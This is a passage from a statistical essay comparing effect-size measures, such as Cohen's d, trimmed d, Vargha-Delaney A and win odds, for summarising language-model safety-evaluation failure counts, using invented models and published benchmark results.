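An analyst could just as reasonably start from each prompt's failure proportion, which is the count divided by 100 because every prompt had 100 responses. The mean of log(1 + proportion) is 0.075 for P and 0.039 for Q, so P looks worse again, although the data are identical. The next table repeats the calculation in four units.

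| Unit | Mean for P | Mean for Q | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per response | 0.075 | 0.039 | 0.26 |
| Failures per 10 responses | 0.332 | 0.331 | 0.00 |
| Failures per 100 responses | 1.02 | 1.57 | −0.55 |
| Failures per 10,000 responses | 3.55 | 5.92 | −1.01 |

When the values are very small, log(1 + y) is almost equal to y, so the comparison is close to one between ordinary means, which P's worst prompt dominates. When the values are large, log(1 + y) behaves like log(y), except at zero, where it stays at 0. The gap between a prompt with no failures and a prompt with one therefore keeps widening as the unit makes the numbers larger. This favours P, because four of its prompts have no failures and every Q prompt has at least one.

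Chen and Roth (2022) proved in *Logs with zeros?* that this problem affects any continuous, increasing function that is defined at zero and behaves like the logarithm for large values. If the share of zeros differs between the two conditions, and the average logarithm of the nonzero values is finite, changing the unit can make the average effect as large or as small as one likes. Multiplying every value by *a* changes the effect by roughly log(*a*) times the difference in the share of nonzero values.

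That approximation closely matches the table. The share of nonzero counts is 40 percentage points lower in P than in Q, so changing the unit from failures per 100 responses to failures per 10,000 should shift the difference between the means by about −0.4 × log(100), or −1.84. The actual shift is −1.82 (author's calculations). Adding a constant other than 1 doesn't help, because it has the same effect on the difference as changing the unit.

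The problem also affects published results. Chen and Roth re-ran analyses that had used a similar function, the inverse hyperbolic sine, in papers from a leading economics journal. In half of the papers they replicated, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimated effect by more than its original size. Economists commonly read such effects as percentage changes, but a percentage change can't depend on whether the data are in dollars or cents.

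No choice of function removes this difficulty. A prompt that goes from no failures to five has no percentage increase, so any average that includes it must assign a value to the step from zero. Chen and Roth show that, when zeros are possible, no measure can do all three of these things: average the effects on individual units, stay the same when the unit of measurement changes, and be determined by the two separate outcome distributions alone. If two models answer the same prompts, the evaluator sees both counts for every prompt and doesn't need the third property, but log(1 + count) still depends on the unit of measurement.

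One alternative they suggest is to express the difference between the ordinary means as a percentage of the baseline mean, which amounts to a rate ratio. This percentage doesn't depend on the unit, but it isn't an average of the effects on individual prompts. Another alternative is to state explicitly how much weight a change from zero gets. A safety team might decide, for example, that a first failure on a prompt matters as much as a doubling on a prompt that already fails. With log(1 + count), the choice of unit determines this weight implicitly.

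### Trimming the extremes

Another method keeps the counts as they are but limits the influence of the extreme ones. In *An alternative to Cohen's standardized mean difference effect size*, Algina, Keselman and Penfield (2005) replace each mean with a 20% trimmed mean and the standard deviation with the square root of a 20% Winsorized variance. They argue that this version measures the separation between two populations better than d does.

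A 20% trimmed mean drops the lowest fifth and the highest fifth of the values and averages the rest. With ten prompts, it drops two values at each end. The remaining values are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for P, with a mean of 1.17, and 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 for Q, with a mean of 4.

Winsorizing replaces the same extreme values instead of dropping them. The two lowest counts are set to the third lowest, and the two highest to the third highest. P's counts of 5 and 88 both become 3, which gives a variance of 1.79. Q's Winsorized variance is 0.89, so the pooled standard deviation is 1.16. Dividing the difference of −2.83 by 1.16 gives −2.45. The usual version multiplies this by 0.643 so that it agrees with ordinary d when the data are normal, which gives −1.57.

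By this measure P is much safer than Q, and the result would be the same whether P's worst prompt had failed 8 times or 100. That stability is often useful, for example if the 88 were a typing error or if a participant in a psychology experiment had fallen asleep. But in a safety evaluation the most extreme prompt may be the most important finding, and trimming is designed to remove it.

In the AIR-Bench data, Qwen failed at least once on only 27% of prompts, so trimming the top fifth of its counts removes all but the smallest nonzero ones. This discards about 99% of Qwen's failures under the fitted distribution, and all of Gemma's. Trimmed d is then roughly 0.1, even though the failure rates differ twelvefold.

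When failures are rarer, the formula gives an undefined effect size. In the StrongREJECT experiment by Broadwater and Broadwater, without the safety instructions, Qwen's failures came from only 57 of the 313 prompts, and with them from 6. Both numbers are below a fifth of 313, so trimming removes every failure in both conditions. The trimmed means and Winsorized variances are then all zero, and the formula divides zero by zero.

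Measures based on medians have a similar problem. Fernandes and colleagues propose one for gene sequencing that starts with the differences between randomly paired values from the two groups. If an analyst applied it directly to the AIR-Bench counts, both the Qwen prompt and the Gemma prompt would have no failures in about 69% of random pairs (author's calculation), so the median difference would be zero. Fernandes and colleagues transform the sequencing counts first, so this problem limits the measure's use for failure counts but is not a criticism of its original use.

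### The defence of d

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used d as their main effect size in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. Their 72 experiments tested whether language models favour themselves, for instance by attaching positive words to their own names and negative words to competitors' names. They acknowledge that the data were often not normal and that variances often differed between conditions, but they chose d because it is standard and widely understood, and because non-normality is generally not a problem in very large samples, nor are unequal variances in balanced ones.

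Cohen's d has the advantage of familiarity, since a reader who has seen hundreds of values has some sense of what 0.3 usually looks like. Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from many studies, relies heavily on standardised differences to combine studies that used different scales. Standardising is less necessary for failure counts, because two safety evaluations can usually both report failures per response. Dividing by the standard deviation replaces that shared unit with one that changes from benchmark to benchmark.

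Large samples make tests on means more trustworthy when the data are skewed, and they make the estimate of d more precise, but they don't change the quantity that d estimates. If an evaluator had thousands of prompts in the same proportions as P's and Q's ten, d would settle at about 0.33 and still hide the same facts. Balanced samples remove the dependence on group sizes, which could move the AIR-Bench value anywhere between 0.35 and 0.87, but the average of two very different variances still wouldn't describe either condition.

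Cohen's d can become very large when nearly all responses fall at one end of a scale, as an experiment by Lehr and colleagues shows. They told GPT-4o that it was a competing model, then measured how often it still paired its real name with words such as "me" and the competitor's with words such as "them". They calculated d as the distance from an even split, divided by the standard deviation. When they told GPT-4o it was Gemini, the average share was 5.8% and d was −2.03. When they told it that it was Claude, the share was 0.1% and d was −46.64. The shares differed by less than six percentage points, but d was 23 times as large in magnitude in the Claude version because almost all the responses were identical, which made the standard deviation only 0.011. A safety evaluation can produce the same inflation if a model refuses, or complies with, nearly everything.

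Lehr and colleagues concede that skewed data make d harder to interpret, and they also count how many responses favoured each side, with a sign test to check whether the split could be due to chance. For the experiments in which models rated job candidates and software, they also report the probability that a random rating of one option exceeds a random rating of the other. If the data are normal with equal variances, that probability can be calculated from d alone. In all 24 of their comparisons, the value calculated from d is within three percentage points of the one they measured directly (author's calculation), so d was a fair summary of those ratings. For P and Q, the same conversion gives a 59% chance that P has the higher count, but P has the higher count in far fewer than half of the possible pairs.

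In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin uses Cliff's delta as the main effect size. It is the probability that a random value from one group is higher than a random value from the other, minus the probability that it is lower. Trimmed d is a secondary measure, included for comparison with earlier work. Ordinary d appears only in a footnote, with a warning that it is misleading as a standardised difference when counts are skewed and include many zeros.

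Żatuchin's company sells a product based on the protocol, and the paper's second version withdraws several results that turned out to come from synthetic data. These problems weaken the paper as evidence, but they don't affect the argument about d, which depends on the formula and the shape of the counts. The argument applies more strongly to safety evaluations than to Żatuchin's data. Across the 250 questions in the largest corrected dataset, the variance of the brand counts was about 1.5 times the mean. For Qwen's fitted failure counts, it is about 84 times the mean (author's calculation).

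## What does Vargha-Delaney A say, and how is it calculated?

Cohen's d starts from two means, so one extreme count can dominate it. Vargha-Delaney A starts from pairs of units instead. An analyst takes one random prompt from each condition and checks which has more failures. If X is the failure count from the first condition and Y the count from the second, then

A = Pr(X > Y) + ½ × Pr(X = Y)

A runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 if every unit in the first condition has more failures than every unit in the second, and 0 if every unit in the first has fewer. At 0.5, neither condition tends to have the higher count, which statisticians call stochastic equality. Counting a tie as half has the same effect, on average, as settling it with a coin toss. It also makes the A values for the two directions add up to 1, so if A is 0.79 for Q against P, it is 0.21 for P against Q.

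Kitchenham and Madeyski, in their supplement to *Recommendations for Analysing and Meta-Analysing Small Sample Size Software Engineering Experiments*, point out that measures like A have a direction as well as a size, so an evaluator has to state which condition comes first. For failure counts, a high A means the first condition tends to have more failures, whereas in much of the literature a higher score means a better result.

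### From heights to counts

The idea is older than its current names. In 1956, Cureton defined a correlation as the share of pairs that favour a hypothesis minus the share that don't. For two groups, this is now called Cliff's delta. In 1971, Wolfe and Hogg proposed reporting the probability that an observation from one group is larger than an observation from the other. In 1992, McGraw and Wong called this probability the common language effect size, because they thought people without statistical training would understand it more easily than d. Wuensch's teaching note *CL* (2015) is unsure about this, since such people "have some funny ideas about probabilities".

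McGraw and Wong's main example was height. In the American figures they used, men averaged 69.7 inches with a standard deviation of 2.8, and women averaged 64.3 with a standard deviation of 2.6. They assumed that both groups follow a normal distribution and calculated

z = (M₁ − M₂) / √(S₁² + S₂²)

where M₁ and M₂ are the means and S₁ and S₂ the standard deviations. Under that assumption, the difference between a random man and a random woman is also normally distributed, with a mean of 5.4 inches and a standard deviation of about 3.8. This gives a z of 1.41. About 92% of a normal curve lies below that value, so a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time.

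For the invented models P and Q, this formula gives the misleading 59% chance that P has the higher count. P actually has the higher count in 18 of the 100 possible pairs. (The values for P and Q in this section are the author's calculations.)

Counting the pairs directly, as Cliff did in 1993 with the measure now called Cliff's delta, avoids the assumption of normality. McGraw and Wong had also proposed a way to adapt their measure to discrete data, such as whole-number counts, but Ruscio and Gera report that Vargha and Delaney found conceptual weaknesses in it. In *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*, Vargha and Delaney (2000) proposed A as a replacement for any variable whose values can be ordered. The definition of A includes ties, so it applies to failure counts without adjustment.

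*Five New Nonparametric Estimators of Common Language Effect Size* (Metsämuuronen, 2025) shows that A is algebraically identical to the probability of superiority when there are two groups. Ruscio's software computes A under that name.

### Counting the hundred pairs

P and Q have ten counts each, which makes 10 × 10 = 100 pairs. The next table groups the pairs by P's count and compares each of P's counts with Q's ten counts, which are 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6.

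| P's count | Prompts with that count | Pairs where Q is higher | Ties | Pairs where Q is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 88 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 10 | 76 | 6 | 18 |

For Q against P, A is therefore (76 + ½ × 6)/100, or 0.79, and Cliff's delta is (76 − 18)/100, or 0.58. Delta always equals 2A − 1, so the two give the same information, and a delta of 0 corresponds to an A of 0.5.

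The result means that if we draw one of Q's counts and one of P's at random, there is a 79% chance that Q's is higher, with ties counted as half.

The 79% describes how often Q's count is higher, not how much higher, so it does not mean that Q fails 79% more. Q produced 40 failures and P produced 100, so Q had 60% fewer failures.

The 79% is also not the share of prompts that are worse under Q, because most of the 100 pairs compare one prompt under P with a different prompt under Q. Q could have more failures than P on six to nine of the ten prompts, depending on which counts belong to the same prompt.

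Ignoring ties when interpreting A can also be misleading. Ruscio and Gera reanalysed a survey in which 516 people rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to accept an offer of casual sex from a stranger. A was 0.82, which they describe as an 82% chance that a random man would respond more favourably than a random woman. But 82% of the women and 26% of the men chose the lowest rating, so at least 21% of the man-woman pairs were ties, and the chance that the man's rating was strictly higher was at most about 71% (author's calculation). The gap is small for P and Q, 76% against 79%, but it grows when many units in both conditions have no failures.

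### Replacing the 88 with an 8

P's worst prompt has more failures than any of Q's ten prompts, whether its count is 7 or 100. Lowering that count from 88 to 8 therefore leaves A at 0.79 but changes the sign of d.

A is this stable because it is an average of ten shares, one for each of P's prompts. Each share is the fraction of Q's counts that are higher than that prompt's count, with ties counted as half. A share lies between 0 and 1, so changing one prompt's count can move A by at most 0.10 with ten prompts per model, or by 0.005 with 200.

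Meissel and Yao (2024), in *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, claim that the only drawback of measures of this type is that they have traditionally been harder to calculate. That is too strong for failure counts. If a count rises from 8 to 88 but still compares the same way with every count in the other group, there are 80 more harmful responses, yet A and delta don't change.

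The same property solves the problem with logarithms, where the choice of unit determined which model looked worse. Changing the unit or taking the logarithm doesn't change which of two counts is larger, so A stays at 0.79. This holds for any transformation that preserves order, provided the analyst applies it to both conditions.

### The difference in failures

A has no unit, so it helps to report it alongside a measure that has one, such as the Hodges-Lehmann shift. To calculate the shift, the analyst subtracts P's count from Q's in each of the same 100 pairs and takes the median of the differences.

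For P and Q, 50 of the differences are 2 or less and the other 50 are 3 or more, so the median difference is 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3. In a typical pair, Q's prompt has about 2.5 more failures per 100 responses than P's. By comparison, the difference between the medians is 3, and the difference between the means is −6.

The measure is called a "shift" because it would estimate the constant amount separating P and Q if Q's distribution were P's moved up by that amount. Here the distributions have different shapes, so adding 2.5 to each of P's counts would not produce anything like Q's. The 2.5 is only the median of the 100 differences.

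The Hodges-Lehmann shift, like A, does not depend on the size of the largest count, so it would still be 2.5 if the 88 were an 8. Like other median-based measures, it is less informative when failures are rare, and it would be zero for the fitted AIR-Bench counts.

### The same number from ranks

AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts, so comparing every prompt under one model with every prompt under another would take about 32 million comparisons. Ranking gives the same answer with much less work. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, give the formula

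A = (R₁/n₁ − (n₁ + 1)/2) / n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of units in the two conditions and R₁ is the sum of the first condition's ranks. The calculation for Q against P goes as follows:

1. Sort all 20 counts together and number them from 1 for the lowest to 20 for the highest.
2. Give equal counts the average of the ranks they occupy. The four zeros occupy ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5. The three counts of 2, one from P and two from Q, occupy ranks 7 to 9, so each gets 8.
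3. Add up Q's ranks: 8 + 8 + 11 + 11 + 13.5 + 13.5 + 16 + 16 + 18.5 + 18.5 = 134.
4. Put the numbers into the formula: (134/10 − 11/2)/10 = 0.79.

The formula works because a count's rank shows how many other counts lie below it, including those from the same condition. If Q's ten counts were ranked only among themselves, their ranks would add up to 55. Subtracting 55 from Q's rank sum of 134 leaves 79, which is the number of pairs in which Q is higher plus half the number of ties.

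That 79 is also the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether two groups differ. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives A, so anyone who has run the test can calculate the effect size from its result. There are two U values, one for each direction of comparison, which here are 79 and 21. The test traditionally uses the smaller, so an analyst who divides the U their software reports by the 100 pairs without checking its direction could get 0.21 and attribute the higher counts to the wrong model.

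Kitchenham and Madeyski give a version that uses average ranks. Q's average rank is 13.4 and P's is 7.6. Dividing the difference, 5.8, by the total number of units, 20, gives 0.29, and adding 0.5 gives 0.79.

A also equals the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard way to judge classifiers. Suppose someone guesses which model a failure count came from, choosing Q whenever the count reaches some cutoff. With a cutoff of 4, this rule correctly assigns six of Q's ten counts to Q but also assigns two of P's, the 5 and the 88, to Q. The ROC curve plots the share of Q's counts assigned to Q against the share of P's counts assigned to Q, for every possible cutoff. For P and Q, the area is 0.79. According to Ruscio and Gera, the letter A refers to this area.

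### Two sets of labels

Researchers often describe A with the words small, medium and large, starting at 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71. These cutoffs are Cohen's thresholds for d (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) in another form. If both conditions have normal distributions with the same variance, then

A = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Wuensch's table gives 56%, 64% and 72% for the same three values of d, although his formula puts the last at 71.4%.

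The usual cutoffs for Cliff's delta are 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474. They don't match the cutoffs for A when those are converted with the formula 2A − 1, as the next table shows (author's calculations). They would match if both sets were conversions of the same thresholds for d.

| Label | d | A converted from d | Delta converted from d | Usual cutoff for delta | A implied by that cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
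| Small | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.147 | 0.57 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.474 | 0.74 |

Meissel and Yao explain the conversion behind the delta cutoffs, which they give as 0.15, 0.33 and 0.47. They start with Cohen's percentage of non-overlap. For two normal curves of equal area, this is the part of the total area they cover that lies under only one of them. It can be calculated as

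(2Φ(d/2) − 1) / Φ(d/2)

For d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the formula gives 14.8%, 33.0% and 47.4% (author's calculation), which match the usual delta cutoffs almost exactly. Meissel and Yao then treat delta as if it were this percentage, so they read a delta of 0.33 as 33% non-overlap, corresponding to a d of 0.5.

Delta differs from the percentage of non-overlap. Suppose every prompt in one condition fails 5 times, while in the other condition half the prompts never fail and half fail 10 times. The distributions share no values, so the non-overlap is 100%, but delta is 0 because each condition has the higher count in half the pairs. Meissel and Yao give an example with scores of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 at one time and 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 at another. They calculate a delta of 0.40 and interpret it as 40% non-overlap, but the non-overlap by Cohen's definition is 46% (author's calculation).

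The mismatch can change the label a result gets. Meissel and Yao also compare teachers' ratings of pupils at two schools and find a delta of 0.12, which is below their cutoff for a small effect. The equivalent A is 0.56, which barely counts as small on the scale for A.

It also affects their argument against d. They convert the delta of 0.12 into a d of 0.16, compare this with the d of 0.31 calculated from the ratings, and conclude that ordinary d overstates the difference by 0.15. Converting through A instead gives a d of about 0.21 (author's calculation), so about a third of the reported discrepancy comes from the conversion.

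An evaluator who wants labels for delta could use 0.11, 0.28 and 0.43, which at least agree with the labels for A. Both sets are still based on conventions for normal data, and neither accounts for harm. The difference between P and Q is large by either standard, with Q as the worse model, even though P produced two and a half times as many harmful responses.

### Weights and more than two conditions

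The basic formula counts every unit equally. Ruscio and Gera describe a weighted version that weights each pair by the product of its two units' weights. They applied it to a survey in which men scored higher than women on questions about economics. The sample did not match the American population in party affiliation, so they gave more weight to people from underrepresented parties. The weighted A was 0.62.

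A safety team could weight each prompt by how often users send it. This could reverse the result for P and Q. If users sent P's worst prompt ten times as often as each of the others, A for Q against P would fall from 0.79 to between 0.38 and 0.44, depending on how often Q failed on that prompt. The prompt would count for more only because it is common, and A would still be the same whether P failed on it 8 times or 88.

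Evaluators often compare more than two models. One extension of A by Vargha and Delaney calculates it for every pair of groups, averages the distances from 0.5 and adds 0.5 to the average. Another compares each group with all the others combined. Both measure how much the groups differ overall, but neither shows which group has higher values, because they ignore the direction of each difference.

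For groups with a natural order, such as successive versions of a model, Ruscio and Gera propose averaging A over neighbouring groups. In their example, a study of pride in seven age groups, this average was only 0.53, but A for the oldest group against the youngest was 0.66. Small changes between model versions could likewise add up to a substantial difference between the first and the last.

Metsämuuronen objects that with several ordered groups, A loses the plain-language interpretation that made it attractive. His alternative is the share of all pairs of units from different groups in which the unit from the higher group also has the higher score. With two groups, it gives the same kind of comparison as A.

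### Adoption in software testing

Results from randomised software testing, like those from repeated sampling of a language model, can vary widely between runs. A randomised testing program can find a bug after 24 test cases in one run and after 274 in the next. Arcuri and Briand reviewed 107 papers published in 2009 at three leading software engineering venues and found 16 that used randomised algorithms. Only five of these included a statistical test, and none reported a standardised effect size.

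They recommended A over d because it is easier to interpret and does not assume normality. They also wanted a unitless measure, since researchers test algorithms on many programs of very different difficulty. In one of their examples, an algorithm needs 100 test cases on one program where another algorithm needs 1, and 100,000 on a second program where the other needs 200,000. The raw differences, 99 and −100,000, make the second result look far more important, although the first is a hundredfold difference and the second only twofold. A puts both results on one scale, but it doesn't preserve the ratios. If the algorithms always took exactly those numbers of test cases, A would be 1 on the first program and 0 on the second.

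Arcuri and Briand also give an example in which means and pairwise comparisons disagree. Random testing usually finds a bug fairly quickly but sometimes takes very long, so its mean is well above its median. They compare it with a hypothetical technique whose results are normally distributed, with the same variance and a mean 15% lower. Comparing means favours the new technique, but they state that the Mann-Whitney test would favour random testing.

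With those numbers, random testing would need fewer test cases in only about 49% of pairs, partly because a normal curve that wide gives the new technique a negative number of test cases in about a fifth of its runs. If the new technique's standard deviation were half as large, the figure would be about 53%, and the two comparisons would disagree as described (author's calculations). The two comparisons can therefore still disagree, and P and Q show this more clearly.

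The paper won the Most Influential Paper award for the 2011 edition of the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE, *Award Lecture*, 2021). A longer follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms*, extended the review to papers from 2010 and again found that most analyses did not properly account for randomness.

Metsämuuronen's rough count of Google Scholar results shows a steady rise in publications that mention A and related measures, which he thinks may be due to free software packages that calculate them. These measures are still much less common than d. He also relays the complaint that A makes it harder to combine results across studies, because other researchers can calculate d from published means and standard deviations, but not A. If a safety evaluation publishes neither A nor the failure count of every unit, other researchers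 can't calculate A later.

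## When does Vargha-Delaney A give the wrong impression?

The AIR-Bench results of Broadwater and Broadwater show what happens to A when most counts are zero. With 150 responses per prompt, 72.7% of the prompts produced no failures from Qwen and 94.9% produced none from Gemma. If an analyst draws a random prompt for Qwen and, independently, another for Gemma, there are four possible outcomes. (All effect sizes for AIR-Bench and for invented counts in this section are the author's calculations.)

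| Random pair of prompts | Share of pairs | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| Neither prompt failed | 69.0% | Tie |
| Only Qwen's prompt failed | 25.9% | Qwen |
| Only Gemma's prompt failed | 3.7% | Gemma |
| Both prompts failed | 1.4% | Unknown from the totals |

If Gemma had the higher count in every pair where both prompts failed, A for Qwen against Gemma would be 0.259 + ½ × 0.690, or 0.604. If Qwen had the higher count in all of those pairs, A would be 0.618. Both values are small by the usual labels, although Qwen's failure rate was about twelve times Gemma's.

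The difference between Qwen and Gemma would still be labeled small if Gemma had never failed. If a model fails at least once on a share f of prompts, its A against a model that never fails is 0.5 + f/2. For Qwen that is 0.636, just below the 0.64 threshold for a medium effect. A model that gives a harmful answer every time to 1% of prompts would have an A of only 0.505 against a model that never fails.

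Ties are responsible because each one counts as half. If T is the share of pairs that tie, and U is the share of the remaining pairs in which the first condition has the higher count, then

A = ½T + (1 − T)U

For AIR-Bench, U is between 0.84 and 0.88, which would be a large effect on its own. But T is about 0.69, so the ½ gets most of the weight in A.

### More responses, fewer ties

The share of ties depends on how many responses the evaluator collects. The next table gives A and the win ratio at three sampling depths. The win ratio is the share of pairs in which Qwen has the higher count divided by the share in which Gemma does. The first row uses the overall failure rates, and the other two use the totals from the two runs.

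| Responses per prompt | Pairs that tie at zero | A | Win ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 0.535 | about 13 |
| 5 | 85% | 0.559 to 0.561 | 9.0 to 10.6 |
| 150 | 69% | 0.604 to 0.618 | 5.1 to 7.4 |

Qwen's failure rate is about twelve times Gemma's in every row, but A rises from 0.535, which is below the 0.56 cutoff for a "small" effect, to about 0.61. At five responses per prompt, A can fall on either side of that cutoff, so the label depends on the few pairs in which both prompts failed.

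With one response per prompt, every count is 0 or 1, and A is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two failure rates. A is therefore the same for failure rates of 7% and 0% as for 57% and 50%. In the AIR-Bench data, more responses per prompt raise A because they reveal failures on prompts that had tied at zero, and more of those failures are Qwen's.

With unlimited responses, A would be the probability that a random prompt is riskier for Qwen than another random prompt is for Gemma. This probability is about 0.83 under the fitted Beta distributions, which would count as a large effect. No evaluation could get close to that value by sampling, because about 40% of pairs would still tie at zero after a million responses per prompt. The 0.83 estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curves very near zero, where there are no data.

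For the invented models P and Q, the number of responses sampled per prompt even changes which model looks safer. Suppose each prompt's true failure probability equals its observed share of failures, such as 88% for P's worst prompt. With one response per prompt, A for Q against P would average 0.47, which makes P look slightly worse. With five it would be just above 0.50, and with the 100 in the example it is 0.79, which makes Q look worse. This happens because P's worst prompt usually fails on the first response, while Q's many prompts with small failure probabilities need more responses before their failures appear.

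Vargha-Delaney A may rise from 0.56 to 0.61 between two evaluations only because the second sampled more responses per prompt. Evaluators who report A should therefore also report how many responses they sampled per prompt.

### Win ratio and win odds

Medical statisticians have debated how to handle ties because some clinical trials also compare people in pairs. A pair is a win for the treatment if the treated patient fared better, and a loss if the untreated patient did. The win ratio divides wins by losses and leaves out ties. The win odds, which Dong, Hoaglin and colleagues (2020), in *The Win Ratio*, introduced as an extension of an older measure, add half the ties to each side. In terms of failure counts X and Y, the formulas are

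Win ratio = Pr(X > Y) / Pr(X < Y)

Win odds = A / (1 − A)

The win odds are A on another scale, so ties pull them towards 1 just as they pull A towards 0.5. For AIR-Bench at 150 responses, the win odds are between 1.53 and 1.62. Some readers may find odds easier to interpret than a probability, but using them doesn't reduce the influence of the zeros.

Whether an effect size counts ties can matter a lot. *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials* (Rylance, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed five Swedish heart trials in which between 75% and 92% of patient pairs were ties, mostly because neither patient had suffered any of the listed events. One trial compared a flu vaccine with a placebo after a heart attack. Its original analysis found a 28% lower rate of death, heart attack or clotting in a stent among vaccinated patients, though with a wide margin of error.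 The win ratio, which ignores ties, was 1.40, but the win odds, which count each tie as half a win for each group, were only 1.04, equivalent to an A of 0.51.

The win odds can be close to 1 even when a treatment prevents a substantial share of rare but serious events, because most people avoid such an event whatever the treatment, so nearly all pairs tie. Rylance and colleagues regard win odds near 1 as clinically negligible, a reading that is hard to apply to these events. They also warn that many ties can inflate the win ratio.

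In their data, follow-up time is the counterpart to sampling depth. In a trial of a clot-removal procedure, ties fell from 89.7% after 30 days to 77.7% after a year, because more patients had suffered an event by then. The win ratio fell from 1.18 to 1.11 over the same period, while the win odds stayed at 1.02.

In *The Success-Odds*, Brunner (2020) argues for replacing the win ratio with the win odds, which he calls success odds. He objects that the win ratio can increase when measurements become less precise. In one example, two treatments have five results each, with an A of 0.68 and a win ratio of 2.125. Rounding the results more and more coarsely raises the win ratio to 2.5, then 2.8, then infinity, although the means and A don't change. Someone could therefore round the results to make the difference between treatments look larger.

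The AIR-Bench table shows a similar pattern. Five responses per prompt measure risk more coarsely than 150 and give a higher win ratio. The win ratio also becomes infinite if one condition never has the higher count, so against a model with no failures, it is infinite whether the other model fails on one prompt or on all of them.

Brunner's other main example is less convincing for safety evaluations. He compares two pairs of treatments, one with success rates of 82.1% and 60% and the other with 99% and 97%. The win ratio is 3.06 for both pairs, while the win odds are 1.57 for the first and 1.04 for the second. He prefers the win odds because there is almost no visible difference between 99% and 97%. But if the successes are safe responses, the second pair has failure rates of 1% and 3%. A developer whose model answers millions of requests would probably want to know that one version fails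 three times as often.

With one response per prompt, the win ratio equals the odds ratio, a standard way to compare two proportions. When failures are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the failure rates, which is why the first row of the AIR-Bench table has a win ratio of about 13. With more responses per prompt, the win ratio compares how often each model has the higher count, so it no longer approximates the twelvefold difference in failures.

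### Reporting the ties

Neither ratio shows how many pairs it is based on. *Covariate Adjustment for the Win Odds* notes that some statisticians find the win odds hard to interpret and prefer to see the win ratio alongside the win difference, the share of wins minus the share of losses. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* also recommends this combination. In one heart failure trial it describes, 75.6% of pairs were ties and the win difference was only 1.9 percentage points.

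For failure counts, the win difference is Cliff's delta, and for AIR-Bench it is between 0.21 and 0.24. An evaluator can avoid choosing a summary by reporting all three shares. Here, Qwen has the higher count in 26% to 27% of pairs, Gemma has the higher count in 4% to 5%, and about 69% are ties. A reader can calculate A, the win ratio and the win odds from these shares.

Another option is to look only at the untied pairs. Qwen has the higher count in 84% to 88% of them. This percentage is useful if the evaluator also reports that only about 31% of all pairs are untied. Without that, the same percentage could describe two models that differ on nearly every prompt or two models that almost never fail.

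Some rank tests for data with many zeros, when the groups are of equal size, remove the same number of zeros from each group before ranking the rest. In the AIR-Bench data, this would remove 4,140 zeros from each model and leave each with 1,554 counts. All of Qwen's remaining counts are above zero, but 1,264 of Gemma's are still zero. For these counts, A is at least 0.81, so the difference now looks large.

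Removing the zeros limits the comparison to the worst 27% of prompts for each model. A safety team may care most about that comparison, but the result no longer applies to a random prompt from the benchmark. An analyst who removes the zeros only for the p-value and calculates A from all the counts still gets an A of about 0.61.

### A tenfold difference in harm

A can also make a large difference look small for reasons other than ties. Suppose model R gives 100 responses to each prompt, failing every time on 10% of its prompts and never on the rest. Model S also fails on 10% of its prompts, but only 10 times on each. R therefore produces ten times as many failures as S.

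R has the higher count in 10% of random pairs, S has it in 9%, and the other 81% are ties, so A for R against S is 0.505. Even among the untied pairs, R has the higher count in only 53%. The two models have the same share of bad prompts, and A is almost unaffected by how bad those prompts are.

For the same reason, A for Q against P stays at 0.79 no matter how many failures P's worst prompt produces, as long as it produces more than any of Q's prompts.

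Whether this is a fault depends on the question. A company might use a model for one narrow task and send it essentially the same prompt all day. If the company doesn't yet know which prompt that will be, A correctly favours P, although the company still has a one in ten chance of getting the prompt that fails 88% of the time.

For a provider that serves all ten prompts equally often, the total failure count matters, and A can't show that P's total is higher. The win ratio, the win odds and the share of untied pairs can't show it either, because they depend only on which count in each pair is higher.

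One advantage of using only the order of outcomes is that an analyst can compare harms without deciding how many minor ones equal a serious one. Rylance and colleagues compared each pair of patients on death first. If the pair tied, they compared heart attacks, and if it was still tied, less serious events. A patient who survived a heart attack therefore counted as better off than one who died. A safety team could likewise compare two prompts on their most dangerous kind of failure first and use the other failures to break ties.

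Such a ranking needs a breakdown by type of harm, because minor outcomes may decide most of the pairs. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* describes a heart valve trial in which deaths accounted for 18.6 of the 26.8 percentage points in the win difference. If nearly all of a safety team's result came from mildly rude answers, the team could not see this from the total alone.

### Three models in a circle

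With more than two conditions, A can contradict itself. Suppose models K, L and M have the following failure counts on three prompts each.

| Model | Failure counts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 4 |
| L | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 6 |
| M | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 5 |

Each comparison has nine pairs and no ties. K has the higher count in five of its pairs with L, because its 2 and its 4 each exceed L's 1, and its 9 exceeds all three of L's counts. L has the higher count in five of its pairs with M, and M has the higher count in five of its pairs with K. A is therefore 5/9, or 0.56, in each comparison, so K is worse than L, L is worse than M, and M is worse than K according to A.

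Statisticians call this intransitivity. A team that switched models whenever A favoured the alternative could go from K to L, to M, and back to K, with each switch appearing to reduce failures. Comparing means or medians can't produce such a cycle, because each model has a single value that doesn't depend on the other models.

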